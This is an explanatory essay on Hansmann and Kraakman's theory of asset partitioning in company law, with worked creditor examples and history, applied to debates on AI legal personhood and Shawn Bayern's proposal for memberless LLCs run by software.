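# Hansmann and Kraakman's Theory of Asset Partitioning and Its Use in Debates on AI Legal Personhood

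## What is asset partitioning?

Asset partitioning is the division of property into separate legal pools, with rules on which creditors may claim on each pool first. A business company is a common example. If the company fails, its creditors can take its property but normally not the shareholders' houses and savings. If a shareholder goes bankrupt, the shareholder's own creditors can take the shares but not the company's goods.

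Two American law professors, Henry Hansmann of Yale and Reinier Kraakman of Harvard, set out a general theory of asset partitioning in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law* (2000). They asked what the law of companies, partnerships and trusts provides that people could not practicably arrange by private contract. They answered that it protects the firm's property from the personal creditors of its owners. They thought limited liability, which protects shareholders' personal assets from the firm's creditors and gets most of the attention, was "of distinctly secondary importance".

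People have since applied the theory to the debate over legal personhood for AI systems, meaning the capacity to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Personhood in this sense does not imply consciousness or moral status. They disagree about whether software can already own things through a suitably arranged company, and about whether an AI with its own assets would be safer or more dangerous to deal with. Much of the disagreement is about who has a claim on which assets.

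### The firm as a common party

A hotel has contracts with its cleaners, laundry, landlord and guests, who mostly have no contracts with one another. Economists call a firm a "nexus of contracts" for this reason, and Hansmann and Kraakman use the phrase literally, to mean that the firm is the one party common to all the contracts. Armour, Hansmann and colleagues (2017), in *Foundations of Corporate Law*, later preferred "nexus *for* contracts", because the older wording fits any network of contractual relationships.

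To play this role, a firm needs managers, meaning people with authority to commit it to contracts. These are the board of directors in a corporation and the general partners in a partnership. The firm also needs what Hansmann and Kraakman call "bonding assets", a pool of property that a counterparty can seize if the firm breaks its promises. Other ways to enforce those promises include criminal penalties for the people behind the firm, public shaming, and refusing to deal with them again. Hansmann and Kraakman consider these poor substitutes for assets, particularly when the firm has many owners who change constantly.

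A human being is able from the start to sign contracts and to back them with assets, called bonding assets. For a sole proprietor, these include everything the proprietor owns, from the business van to the family car. A company also has managers who can sign contracts and bonding assets to back them, but those assets are at least partly distinct from what its owners and managers own.

Hansmann and Kraakman use "creditor" for anyone to whom the firm still owes a contractual obligation. A hotel's creditors, for example, include a bank that has lent it money, workers waiting for wages, and guests who have paid for next week's room. A pedestrian hit by the hotel's van is not a creditor in this sense, and Hansmann and Kraakman treat such people separately.

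### Protection in two directions

Asset partitioning starts with an entity that can own things in its own name, which determines which assets belong to the firm. The law then ranks creditors' claims on the firm's assets and on the owners' personal assets. *Affirmative* asset partitioning gives the firm's creditors a claim on the firm's assets ahead of the owners' personal creditors. *Defensive* asset partitioning gives the owners' personal creditors a claim on the owners' personal assets ahead of the firm's creditors. Limited liability is the strongest defensive rule because it gives the firm's creditors no claim on the owners' personal assets.

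Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire later renamed both ideas. *The New Business Entities in Evolutionary Perspective* (2005) replaced "affirmative partitioning" with "entity shielding", a term from their working paper of the previous year. *Law and the Rise of the Firm* (2006) added "owner shielding" as the name for defensive partitioning.

Affirmative partitioning varies in how much it restricts an owner's personal creditors. In a partnership at will, which any partner may leave at any time, a bankrupt partner's creditors can generally foreclose on the partner's interest and force the partnership to liquidate, although the partnership's own creditors are paid first from the proceeds. Hansmann and Kraakman call such a partnership a weak-form entity. A business corporation is a strong-form entity because it adds liquidation protection. A bankrupt shareholder's creditors can only acquire the shareholder's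 position, and a shareholder usually needs majority support to force liquidation.

Nonprofit corporations, cities and charitable trusts are super-strong entities, and so are spendthrift trusts, which people set up to protect money from a beneficiary's recklessness. In a super-strong entity, personal creditors cannot reach even the beneficiary's interest, so someone can go through bankruptcy and remain a beneficiary. Paternalism explains some of this protection, and the rest is practical, since nobody could work out what one resident's share of municipal services is worth or how to sell it to pay a debt.

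The labels for the grades of asset partitioning have changed over time. In their 2002 draft *Legal Entities, Asset Partitioning, and the Evolution of Organizations*, Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire called the corporation "semi-strong" and kept "strong" for nonprofits. By 2006 the three grades were weak, strong and complete, and the corporation was again classed as strong.

A table in the 2000 article sorts the common American legal forms by both kinds of partitioning, and four of its rows cover most of what matters here. A limited liability company (LLC) is a flexible American business form whose owners are called members.

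| Form | Firm's creditors' claim on the firm's assets (affirmative) | Personal creditors' claim on the owner's assets (defensive) |
|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietorship | Shared with personal creditors, no liquidation protection | Shared with the firm's creditors |
| Partnership at will | First, no liquidation protection | First until 1978, shared since |
| Business corporation or LLC | First, with liquidation protection | Exclusive |
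| Nonprofit corporation | Exclusive | Exclusive |

Only the sole proprietorship, which is not a separate entity, lacks affirmative partitioning. Defensive partitioning is less consistent, and was even less so in the past. Around 1900, many American banks had double liability, under which shareholders could lose their investment and also owe up to the par value of their shares. In California from 1849 to 1931, a shareholder with five percent of a corporation owed five percent of whatever it could not pay, without limit. Hansmann and Kraakman first counted this pro rata rule as a mild form of defensive partitioning. Hansmann and colleagues withdrew that view in the 2002 draft, reasoning that the rule only divides a debt among the owners and does not separate their assets from the firm's.

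In nearly every standard legal form, a manager's personal creditors cannot claim the firm's assets, and the firm's creditors cannot claim the manager's. A lender to a hospital therefore has no need to ask about its director's mortgage. The rule seems obvious for most firms, but it has to be spelled out for trusts because the trustee holds legal title to the trust property. Trust law divides the property in the trustee's name into two pools, so that the trustee's personal creditors can reach only the trustee's own property.

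### A worked example

Suppose a single owner has a firm with assets of 50 and debts of 80, as well as personal assets of 60 and personal debts of 40. The assets total 110 and the debts total 120, so the creditors together must lose at least 10. How the loss is divided among them depends on the partition.

| Rule | Firm's creditors (owed 80) | Personal creditors (owed 40) | Owner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
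| No partition | 73.3 | 36.7 | 0 |
| Affirmative partitioning only | 75.7 | 34.3 | 0 |
| Affirmative, with personal creditors first in personal assets | 70 | 40 | 0 |
| Affirmative, with limited liability | 50 | 40 | 20 |

With no partition, all creditors share the 110 in proportion to their claims and recover about 92 percent. With affirmative partitioning only, the firm's creditors take the firm's 50 and are still owed 30. They claim that 30 from the owner's personal assets of 60, alongside the personal creditors, who are owed 40. Each group recovers about 86 percent of its claim on those assets, so the firm's creditors get another 25.7 and the personal creditors get 34.3. Under the old partnership rule, in force in the United States until 1978, the personal creditors would take their 40 from the 60 first and leave 20 for the firm's creditors. With limited liability, the firm's creditors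 can collect only the firm's 50, the personal creditors are paid in full, and the owner keeps 20.

In this example, affirmative partitioning moves only 2.4 from the owner's personal creditors to the firm's creditors. Limited liability costs the firm's creditors 25.7, most of which goes to the owner. Affirmative partitioning also means that a lender to the firm loses fairly little if it badly misjudges the owner's personal finances. If the owner's personal debts turn out to be 400 instead of 40, the firm's creditors get 18.3 instead of 73.3 without a partition. With affirmative partitioning they still get about 54, because they have first claim on the firm's 50.

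American law offers no "affirmative only" form to a single owner, since a partnership needs at least two people. Hansmann and Kraakman think a "partnership sole" would make sense, but note that an owner can get roughly the same result by incorporating and then co-signing the company's most important contracts. The split in that row also assumes that the firm's creditors claim only their unpaid 30 from the owner. Under section 723 of the US Bankruptcy Code (reproduced by the American Bankruptcy Institute), the trustee of a bankrupt partnership claims the full amount of the partnership's debts from a bankrupt partner's estate. Here the trustee would claim 80 and the personal creditors 40, so the trustee would receive 40 of the estate's 60. The firm's creditors need only 30 of that. If the surplus goes back to the partner's estate, they end with their whole 80 and the personal creditors with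 30.

### What affirmative partitioning is good for

The main benefit is cheaper monitoring for creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman illustrate this with a company that owns a hotel chain as well as oil fields and refineries. It can run the hotel and oil businesses as two divisions of one corporation, or put each into a subsidiary under a parent that holds only the subsidiaries' shares. The same board controls the same total assets either way, but credit may be cheaper with subsidiaries.

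A company may put its hotels and its oil business in separate subsidiaries because creditors tend to know one business better than the other. A firm that supplies linen to the hotels probably supplies other hotels too, so it has a fair idea of how the trade is going and whether this chain is well run, but it knows little about refineries. If both businesses belong to the same corporation, trouble in the oil business can leave the linen bill unpaid, so the supplier must either study oil or charge for the risk. With separate subsidiaries, it can more or less ignore oil, and the refinery's suppliers can ignore hotels.

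Splitting up a single firm illustrates asset partitioning clearly, but it is weak evidence for the theory's importance. Hansmann and Kraakman describe the gains from doing so as relatively modest. In *External and Internal Asset Partitioning*, Hansmann and Squire (2016) compared the boundaries inside corporate groups with the boundary between a firm and its investors. They found that the internal boundaries offer fewer potential benefits and often cost more.

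The case for partitioning is stronger when a firm has many owners. If a firm had no partition and one of its owners also had stakes in three other businesses, a lender to the firm would have to worry about that owner's personal debts and the health of the other businesses, since a failure in any of them could send creditors after the owner's share of the firm. The lender would have to do the same for every other owner, and start again whenever shares changed hands. Hansmann and Kraakman expect that most lenders would not try, and would instead charge more for the uncertainty or refuse to lend. This monitoring argument is the part of the theory that became influential. According to *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017), a later critique, it is the predominant advantage in an account with "unrivaled supremacy among business law scholars".

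If the three other businesses had limited liability, their failures would not reach the owner's share in the first firm. Hansmann and colleagues argued in 2006 that this is not a full substitute for entity shielding, using the example of a medieval merchant with partnerships in Florence, Bruges and Rome. A wool supplier in Florence would have to verify from a distance that the firms in Bruges and Rome had limited liability and kept it. Even then, the merchant might personally guarantee their debts, start a fourth firm without limited liability, or run up bills at home. Entity shielding for the Florence firm protects the supplier against all of these risks. Entity shielding also lets a bankruptcy court in Rome pay the Rome firm's creditors without first valuing everything the partners own elsewhere. I find no gap in the argument as it applies to monitoring.

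Priority alone doesn't stop an owner's personal creditor from forcing a sale of the firm's assets. A running hotel is worth more than its beds and carpets would fetch at auction, and lawyers call the difference going-concern value. A creditor who can force a sale can destroy that value, or threaten to destroy it in order to extract more than the sale would bring in. Liquidation protection prevents this by denying personal creditors the power to force a sale. The 2000 article focuses mostly on the owners' creditors, but an owner who withdraws at a bad moment can do the same damage, because that owner gets the cash while all the owners share the loss. Hansmann and colleagues therefore included protection against both in their 2006 definition of strong entity shielding.

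Partitioning also lets owners and creditors divide risks according to how well each can bear them, which depends, for instance, on how diversified they are. A hotel's lenders bear the risks of the hotel business but are largely protected from the owners' divorces and bad investments.

### What it costs

Hansmann and Kraakman concede that smaller and more uniform pools of assets go bankrupt more often. In a single corporation, oil profits can cover the hotels' losses in a bad year. Once the hotels have their own pool, the same losses may lead to costly bankruptcy proceedings.

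The other drawback they concede is that whoever controls two pools of assets may move assets from one to the other at the expense of creditors. If the hotel company is close to insolvency, the parent has an incentive to move its assets to the oil company. In the worked example, an owner with limited liability who takes 20 out of the firm just before it fails leaves the firm's creditors with 30 instead of 50, and keeps 40 instead of 20. Courts can undo transfers that cheat creditors (fraudulent conveyance), hold a company's owners liable for its debts (veil-piercing), or rank an insider's claims below those of other creditors (equitable subordination). Some legal systems also require a minimum amount of capital. Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that these protections are far from perfect and have costs of their own.

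In 2006, Hansmann and colleagues added that entity shielding invites abuse even without limited liability. A merchant can put assets into one partnership, borrow against them, then move them to another partnership and borrow against them again, in effect selling them twice. They expected this to happen less often in firms with several owners, who have little reason to let one of them do it at the others' expense. Because a sole owner has no partners to object, they regarded the rise of single-owner firms as one of the more serious challenges for the law. Liquidation protection also has a drawback, since minority owners who cannot withdraw their money have less defence against whoever controls the firm.

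None of these papers quantifies the benefits of affirmative partitioning against its drawbacks. Every standard form of enterprise now has it, which is decent but indirect evidence that the benefits usually outweigh the drawbacks, though it doesn't show by how much or for whom.

### A thin idea of a legal person

Hansmann and Kraakman define a legal entity as a legal person, other than a human being, that can contract through designated managers and has its own pool of assets. The entity's creditors must have priority over the personal creditors of its owners and managers in claims on those assets. Under this definition, an entity does not need limited liability or more than one owner.

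The test is easy to apply, but some of its results are odd. Lawyers long disagreed about whether a partnership is a legal person, and doubters could cite the old rule that a plaintiff had to name every partner in the suit. Under this test a partnership is an entity, though a weak one. Hansmann and colleagues say it became one in Anglo-American law more than 300 years ago, when partnership creditors gained first claim on partnership property. The common-law trust also qualifies, though it is often said to have no legal personality. Under the law as of 2000, marriage qualified in Wisconsin and Arizona, where creditors of the marriage had an exclusive claim on marital property. In California, one spouse's separate creditor could pursue all of the marital property, which is more than the creditor could have reached if the couple had owned it jointly without marrying. Hansmann and Kraakman suggest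 that marriage there might be an "anti-entity".

Hansmann and Kraakman deliberately set aside the questions of what a juridical person really is and whether a group can have a will, which take up most of the older literature, dating back to nineteenth-century German scholarship. They call such matters "tangential to our concerns" and chose the term "legal entity" partly to avoid them. The dispute has continued. Micheler and Chim (2025), in *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics*, defend the view that organizations are social entities with autonomous structures, for which the company is a legal vehicle. *How Organizations Shape Corporate Law*, a post setting out the same theory, rejects the rival views of corporations as "mere fictions or aggregates". One could accept this theory and still accept Hansmann and Kraakman's account of creditors' claims, since the two address different questions.

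The term "legal personality" can also conflate distinct concepts. Pargendler (2024) separates three: legal capacity, which is the ability to bear rights and duties at all; asset partitioning; and "regulatory partitioning", which keeps a company's legal sphere separate from its members' for legal consequences beyond the partitioning of assets. The thin definition covers only the first two. Armour and colleagues, including Hansmann, Kraakman and Pargendler, had earlier described legal personality as a "handy label" for rules about assets, authority and lawsuits. They saw no functional reason to extend the label to other attributes of personhood, such as ethnicity or civil rights.

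## Why can contracts not do the work of company law?

Creditors often agree privately on who ranks first, and a lender may accept a place behind another in return for a higher interest rate. If such agreements could give a firm's creditors first claim on the firm's assets, company law would merely save people some drafting. Several leading scholars took roughly this view before 2000. Hansmann and Kraakman quote Richard Posner, who wrote that corporation law mainly supplies standard terms that firms could write for themselves if necessary. To test the idea, they imagine a legal system that has contract, property and agency law (the rules under which one person can commit another to a contract) but no law of companies, partnerships or trusts.

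### One owner

Suppose a baker wants the bakery's creditors to have first claim on the ovens, the flour and the unpaid invoices. By default, all the baker's creditors have an equal claim on everything the baker owns. A clause in the flour merchant's contract cannot bind the baker's personal creditors, such as a landlord or credit card company, because they never agreed to it. The baker would need every current and future personal creditor to agree to rank behind the bakery's creditors on those assets.

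The waivers would have to identify which assets and creditors belong to the bakery, although both change every week, and personal creditors would want something in return for signing. Morgan Ricks, a law professor at Vanderbilt, doubts in *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* that this would be too expensive. A standard clause could cover any assets the debtor uses mainly in business, and partnership law already works despite some uncertainty about which property belongs to the firm.

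A bigger difficulty is that the flour merchant cannot tell whether the baker has collected every waiver. Suppose the baker owns only the bakery's assets, worth 50, and owes suppliers 50. The baker runs short of money at home and asks a new lender for a personal loan of 50. A lender who signs a waiver will get nothing if the baker goes bankrupt, so the baker can borrow more easily without asking for one. If the baker spends the loan and then goes bankrupt, the lender and the suppliers share the 50 equally, and the suppliers get 25 instead of 50. They can sue the baker for breaking the promise to collect waivers, but the baker has no money left, and they have no claim against the lender, who promised them nothing.

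Hansmann and Kraakman point out that the baker is most tempted to skip a waiver when insolvency is near, which is when the suppliers most need the protection. To be safe, the suppliers would have to monitor all of the baker's private borrowing.

### Several owners

If ten people own the bakery together, they need waivers from ten sets of personal creditors, and each owner has less reason to get them. In their 2006 study, Hansmann and colleagues explain that an owner who obtains a waiver alone bears the cost of more expensive personal credit, while all the owners share the savings from cheaper credit for the firm. With ten equal owners, one who skips the waiver avoids that entire personal cost and bears about a tenth of the firm's extra borrowing cost. The owners would find it hard to police one another, especially if shares were often transferred.

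Ordinary property law also gives co-owners no liquidation protection. They would hold the bakery as "tenants in common", and any of them could ask a court to divide the property, or to sell it and share out the proceeds. Co-owners can promise one another not to do this, but American courts enforce such promises only for a reasonable period, and the promise probably would not bind a bankrupt owner's creditors.

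The owners might instead transfer everything to a manager who promises to run the bakery for their benefit. The owners' personal creditors could then no longer seize the ovens, but the manager's could. Trust law solves this by separating trust property from the trustee's own. Hansmann and Kraakman note that in civil-law countries without trust law, people who hand property to a manager this way almost always choose a bank or another institution that is very unlikely to fail. In common-law countries, private individuals have long served as trustees. This is good evidence for the argument, because people seem to behave differently where the law does not supply the partition. But it also shows that people willing to use a bank have a workaround.

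### What the law supplies instead

Company law makes the waivers unnecessary. The firm can own property, so its assets are whatever it holds title to, and its creditors are the people who contracted with it. The law also in effect adds a term to every contract between an owner and a personal creditor, which ranks the personal creditor behind the firm's creditors in any asset the owner transfers to the firm or buys in its name. Hansmann and Kraakman say this term has to be mandatory. If an owner and a personal lender could agree to drop it, the flour merchant would again have to check the owner's private loans.

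Giving a firm's creditors first claim on its assets reduces the rights of the owner's personal creditors without their consent. Hansmann and Kraakman reply that title in the firm's name gives personal creditors notice, and that these creditors usually gain too, because the owner's shares rise in value when an asset goes into the firm. Hansmann and Kraakman expect owners to transfer assets only when the benefits exceed the costs. That is plausible for a solvent owner, but an owner close to bankruptcy may transfer assets because doing so harms the personal creditors.

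### Why security interests are only a partial substitute

A security interest is a creditor's right to take particular property if the debtor does not pay, as with a mortgage. It binds other creditors who never agreed to it, so it looks like a way to rank creditors without company law. Under Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs most secured lending in the United States, a debtor can even pledge types of property it will acquire later.

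The assets can therefore change without new paperwork, but the public filing must name each secured creditor, so the bakery would need a new filing whenever it made a contract with a new supplier, worker or customer. In their 2002 draft, Hansmann and colleagues say that an entity creates a "double floating lien", a claim that covers a changing pool of assets for a changing group of creditors. Security interests also provide no liquidation protection.

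A firm could instead borrow everything from one bank and pledge all its assets to that bank, as many small firms do. Hansmann and Kraakman give two reasons why this would not be enough. Workers, suppliers and customers would still care whether the firm would survive, and without entity shielding its survival would depend on each owner's private finances. The bank would also have the same problem, since its depositors would be exposed to the debts of its shareholders.

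Hansmann and Kraakman accept that if the law allowed security interests for a changing group of creditors, these might rank creditors' claims well enough, though they still would not provide liquidation protection. Ricks thinks that firms could already make filing cheap and routine, and that creditors too small to bother with it do not study a firm's finances anyway. The impossibility of replacing company law with contracts is therefore partly a result of American filing rules. The argument is stronger as an account of the past, because broad floating liens became available in the United States only in the mid-twentieth century, long after partnerships and companies.

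### Limited liability by contract

Limited liability is much easier to arrange by contract. Suppose the only legal entity is a partnership whose owners are personally liable for its debts. The firm can put a clause in each of its contracts limiting the other party's claims to the firm's assets. The owners' personal creditors do not have to sign anything. Owners also have less reason to cheat, because leaving out the clause exposes every owner's personal assets, and all the owners share any saving on the firm's credit. The main difficulty is persuading small suppliers, who often use their own standard forms, to accept the clause.

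English businesses tried to use contracts in place of company law. Before 1844, manufacturing firms could not generally incorporate, so large ones formed joint stock companies, which had transferable shares but roughly the legal character of partnerships. There were nearly a thousand by 1844, some with thousands of shareholders. Many put "Limited" in their names and on their stationery, and wrote limited liability clauses into their contracts. In 1852, a court held that a standard clause in all of a company's contracts with creditors was effective. In 1854, another court held that a clause in the company's founding deed did not bind creditors, even those who knew about it. Parliament made incorporation with limited liability generally available in 1855. Large firms with many owners had formed without it, though the contractual route was clumsy and its legal status was uncertain for years.

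Hansmann and Kraakman think limited liability has benefits. Shareholders have less need to worry about one another's wealth, and they agree more easily because each decision affects them in proportion to their shares. Lenders have more reason to monitor the managers. But limited liability also tempts owners to take excessive risks at creditors' expense, and milder rules provide many of the same benefits. Shares in some firms with unlimited liability traded publicly into the twentieth century. Hansmann and Kraakman think the drawbacks and benefits are sometimes closely balanced, which would explain why legal forms vary so much in how far they protect owners.

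### People who never signed a contract

A contract cannot limit what the bakery's owners owe a pedestrian hit by its van, because the pedestrian has no contract with the firm. Only the law can provide limited liability in tort, a doctrine Hansmann and Kraakman call "of very dubious efficiency". A bank that lends to a limited company can charge for the risk, but a pedestrian cannot choose what kind of firm owns the van. If the company cannot pay for the injury, the victim bears part of the cost of its business, and owners have a reason to choose a legal form that lets them avoid such costs. Hansmann and Kraakman regard the rule as a historical accident that perhaps arose because tort claims large enough to bankrupt a company were rare while the law was taking shape.

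Hansmann and Kraakman would replace limited liability for torts with unlimited liability in proportion to shareholding, which they first proposed in a 1991 article, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. Suppose a company has assets of 100, owes 100 to lenders and suppliers, and causes injuries worth 200. With limited liability and equal ranking for all claims, the victims would get about 67. Under the proposal, the lenders and suppliers would take the company's 100 and the victims would claim their 200 from the shareholders, so a shareholder with five percent would owe 10. Hansmann and Kraakman rank victims behind contract creditors so that the value of a loan to the company does not depend on how rich its shareholders are. Each shareholder's liability also does not depend on the others' wealth, so they expect that shares could still trade freely.

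The victims would then have to collect money from possibly thousands of people. Hansmann and Kraakman say creditors of some companies did this at reasonable cost in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. That shows it can be done, but not how well it would work against today's shareholders.

Tort claims also strengthen the case that contract cannot provide entity shielding. If one of the bakery's owners injures someone while driving on holiday, the victim will not have signed a waiver. Even if the owners had collected every waiver they could, the victim's claim on that owner's share of the ovens would rank equally with the claims of the bakery's creditors.

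### When entity shielding arose

*Law and the Rise of the Firm* (Hansmann and colleagues, 2006) traces entity shielding through ancient Rome, medieval Italy, England and the United States. The ordinary Roman partnership did not have it. Romans often did business through a slave, who managed a fund called a *peculium*. A master who stayed out of the management was liable only for the value of the fund and anything already taken out of it. But the master's personal creditors seem to have had an equal claim on the fund. The evidence for this is indirect. Roman law expressly gave priority to the creditors of a special fund for sons with military honours, which suggests that creditors of ordinary funds had none. The *peculium* therefore seems to have had limited liability without entity shielding, a combination found, according to the study, in no other significant class of commercial organization.

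Private businesses in Rome seem to have managed without entity shielding, apparently because rich families could finance most of them alone. Some firms that worked for the Roman state had tradable shares, and the study infers from this that they had strong entity shielding.

In medieval Italy, partnership creditors gradually gained first claim on partnership assets as city-states developed bankruptcy procedures, from the early thirteenth century, and as cheap paper and double-entry bookkeeping made it easier to tell a firm's assets from a partner's. Partners often promised not to join any other partnership, so they seem to have wanted more protection than the law gave them. The study suggests that the promise was partly meant to stop another firm's failure from spreading to theirs. But it also kept partners from diversifying their investments, and if a partner broke the promise, it presumably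 did not bind the other firm's creditors. If the study is right about the motive, this is a historical example of the problem that Hansmann and Kraakman describe in theory.

In 1310 Siena, then Europe's leading banking city, passed a statute that made each partner liable for only a proportional share of the firm's debts. According to the study, this damaged the credit of Sienese firms so badly that Florence had permanently overtaken the city by the time Siena repealed the statute in 1342. Lenders evidently cared a lot about partners' personal wealth. The episode is not evidence against proportional liability for torts, which would increase what shareholders owe without affecting contract debts.

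### Is entity shielding the only essential part?

Hansmann and Kraakman claim that entity shielding is the only essential contribution of organizational law. By "essential" they mean that people could not get the same result from contract, property and agency law "at any price that is even remotely conceivable". Rules on voting, directors' duties and share transfers are useful, but people could write them into contracts.

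Later in the article, Hansmann and Kraakman concede two possible exceptions. One is the limit on owners' withdrawal rights. The law may have to provide this limit too, since co-owners cannot promise forever not to divide their property, and they suggest treating it as a third element of asset partitioning. The other is the rule that the people who control a nonprofit may not take its profits. Founders could put this rule in a contract, but they probably could not stop themselves from later agreeing to change it. Hansmann and Kraakman play down this exception because it concerns relatively few organizations and contracts can come close to the same result. The limit on withdrawal rights matters more because it affects ordinary businesses.

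Ricks builds a rival theory on a similar point. He thinks organizational law is at least as important for letting owners give up their property rights in particular business assets, so that none of them can withdraw one. Suppose five people combine five machines in a business, and one of them could make 30 more by using a machine elsewhere. Removing it would cost the others 40, but they can prove a loss of only 5, because courts do not award damages for speculative losses such as future profits. The owner leaves, pays 5 and keeps 25, and the five together are 10 worse off. Partnership law would make the owner hand over the whole 30. It would also require a buyer who knew the facts to use the machine for the partnership. Ricks finds these rules in nineteenth-century treatises and argues that they applied even when one partner held the legal title.

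The 2006 study gives the best answer in its response to earlier scholars, who had argued that companies mattered because they locked in owners' capital. Hansmann and colleagues observe that business partners have long made enforceable promises not to withdraw early. They admit that damages may be too low to deter a partner from leaving, and that courts may not enforce a promise that lasts forever. Still, they think company law only strengthens a commitment that owners can already make to one another. But a promise among owners cannot bind their personal creditors, and locking in the owners achieves little if those creditors can still force a sale of the firm's assets.

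This is a good reason to keep creditors at the centre of the theory, but it does not show that entity shielding is the only essential part. An owner's heirs have not signed the agreement either, and the study accepts that special rules may be needed to stop them from withdrawing. Ricks calls the two theories complementary and disputes only the claim that entity shielding is the one essential role, or even the main one.

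Ricks also argues that creditors benefit less than Hansmann and Kraakman suggest. A company can guarantee its owner's personal debts, which gives the owner's creditors a direct claim on the company's assets, and companies in the same group often guarantee one another's debts. The ranking of creditors is therefore not really mandatory, and Ricks says that checking for guarantees is in principle no easier than checking for waivers. He adds that a secured lender can look up existing claims in a public file, while an ordinary creditor of a company has to trust what the company says about its debts.

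A company can weaken entity shielding by guaranteeing its owners' personal debts, but these guarantees should be easier for a supplier to check for than missing waivers. The supplier has to watch only one company's commitments, rather than the private borrowing of every owner. Company law also ranks personal creditors behind the firm's creditors by default, whereas in a system of waivers they rank equally unless they agree otherwise. In a firm with several owners, the others have good reason to refuse to let it guarantee one owner's personal debts, but a sole owner who controls the company can have it give the guarantee without anyone else's consent.

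## Can software already own assets through a company with no members?

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014) that American law already allows an LLC to continue with no members after its sole owner leaves, and that software could then run it.

The software would still not be a legal person. The company would hold title to any house or bank account, and the software would decide what the company does with it. In the 2021 book *Autonomous Organizations*, Bayern accepts that a robot cannot formally buy a house, but says this usual view is wrong in practice.

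Bayern's starting point was Bitcoin, which lets a program hold and spend money without a bank. A program could sell backup storage, take payment in bitcoins and use them to rent disk space. It could also run a network of vending machines and pay people to refill them. But if such a program broke a supply contract, it would be unclear whom the supplier could sue. If the program operated through an LLC, the supplier could sue the LLC, which would have assets of its own.

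### The four steps

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the technique as follows:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a software system determines, within whatever terms the agreement sets.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment the system runs on and any intellectual property that covers it.
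4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The second step relies on a principle from *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2016), which Bayern first published in 2015. An enforceable agreement can give legal effect to the output of any process, as long as people can verify the output. Some firms already pay their owners according to formulas that only software calculates.

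The software does not need to be intelligent. In Cambridge University Press' *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), Bayern counts this as a strength, because the law can avoid deciding how autonomous a system must be. A simple program that brokers cloud storage would be enough. It would need a way to respond to lawsuits, or it would lose them by default, but the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

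### Ninety days without a member

The fourth step is the controversial one. Section 701(a)(3) of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act of 2006, a model law on which more than twenty states base their LLC statutes, dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. An LLC can be without members for ordinary reasons. For example, a family might put its property in an LLC whose agreement gives the children thirty days to take over after the surviving parent dies, and the company may have no members until they do.

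Section 110(c) lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list includes a member's right to ask a court to dissolve the company for fraud, oppression or illegality, but not the 90-day rule. Bayern concludes that the agreement can extend the 90 days or remove the limit.

In 2014 Bayern conceded that the omission might be an oversight. The act's 2013 revision makes that less likely, and so supports Bayern better than the earlier version used in the original argument. The list of mandatory rules, now in section 105(c), still omits the 90-day rule. The official comment on section 701 also describes everything in that section as a default rule, except dissolution by a court or by the state's administrators. This does not quite settle the matter, because the drafters may have expected people to adjust the 90 days for families like the one above, rather than to create companies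 that would never have members again.

Some states have their own rules on how long an LLC may go without members. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, a short version of the argument, Bayern points to New York, where an LLC may go without members for 180 days "or such other period" as its operating agreement provides. The word "period" suggests that the time has to end. Virginia lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default time limit for replacing the last one.

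### Why one state may be enough

American courts generally apply the law of the state that chartered a company to its internal affairs, including who its members are. So if one state allows memberless LLCs, a founder can form one there and do business elsewhere. Other states normally require the company to register, but registration does not change its internal rules. A company that fails to register may be unable to sue in the state's courts until it does.

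This doctrine protects only the company's internal arrangements. Another state can still regulate what the company does there, for example by requiring a human licence-holder for a particular trade.

### If the law insists on members

Bayern has two fallbacks in case courts reject a company with no members. In the first, the founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then leaves both. Each company still has one member, so the 90-day rule never applies. Corporate statutes generally bar companies that own each other from voting those shares, but LLC statutes usually have no such rule. The companies would not need to vote anyway, since their operating agreements already require them to follow the software's decisions.

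The second fallback keeps human members but makes it practically impossible for them to act. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, picked almost at random and paid a small sum to join. Any new decision or amendment needs 990 votes. The founder pays 20 of the members to promise to vote no on everything, which leaves at most 980 possible votes in favour. In a less contrived version, four people who support the project agree that they can interfere with the software only if all four consent.

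Both versions protect the assets better than leaving the founder as sole member, because a sole member could by default rewrite the agreement and take them. But under the uniform act, the human members can still ask a court to dissolve the LLC if it cannot practicably carry on under its operating agreement, and the agreement cannot waive this right. Bayern suggests that members could promise in separate contracts not to use it, but a court might not enforce such a promise because the act makes the right mandatory. Bayern's better reply is that courts rarely order dissolution, and that a company whose software is running as planned is not deadlocked.

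### Would a court accept it?

Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who criticized the idea in blog posts and a 2019 article, argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member leaves. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a memberless LLC is no longer an LLC. Scherer also argues that statutes based on the uniform act require either members or managers to run the company.

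Bayern replies that the New York definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute provides for LLCs without members. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC falls into one category or the other, whoever runs it. The act also allows "shelf" LLCs, which people form without members and keep until they need them. These replies refute the claim that an LLC must have a member at every moment. They give weaker support to the idea that an LLC can permanently have no members, because a shelf company is meant to gain members later.

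Bayern adds that a dissolved company continues to exist while someone winds up its affairs. This can take years, and software might do the winding up. A company in this phase is a poor substitute for a working business. Bayern, Burri and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* that it is uncertain how far such a company could make new contracts.

Scherer objects more broadly that the result is absurd. Bayern answers with a story about a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours find out and sue. It is hard to say what legal wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if they win. Lawyers also once thought one-person companies were a dubious loophole, but such companies are now routine.

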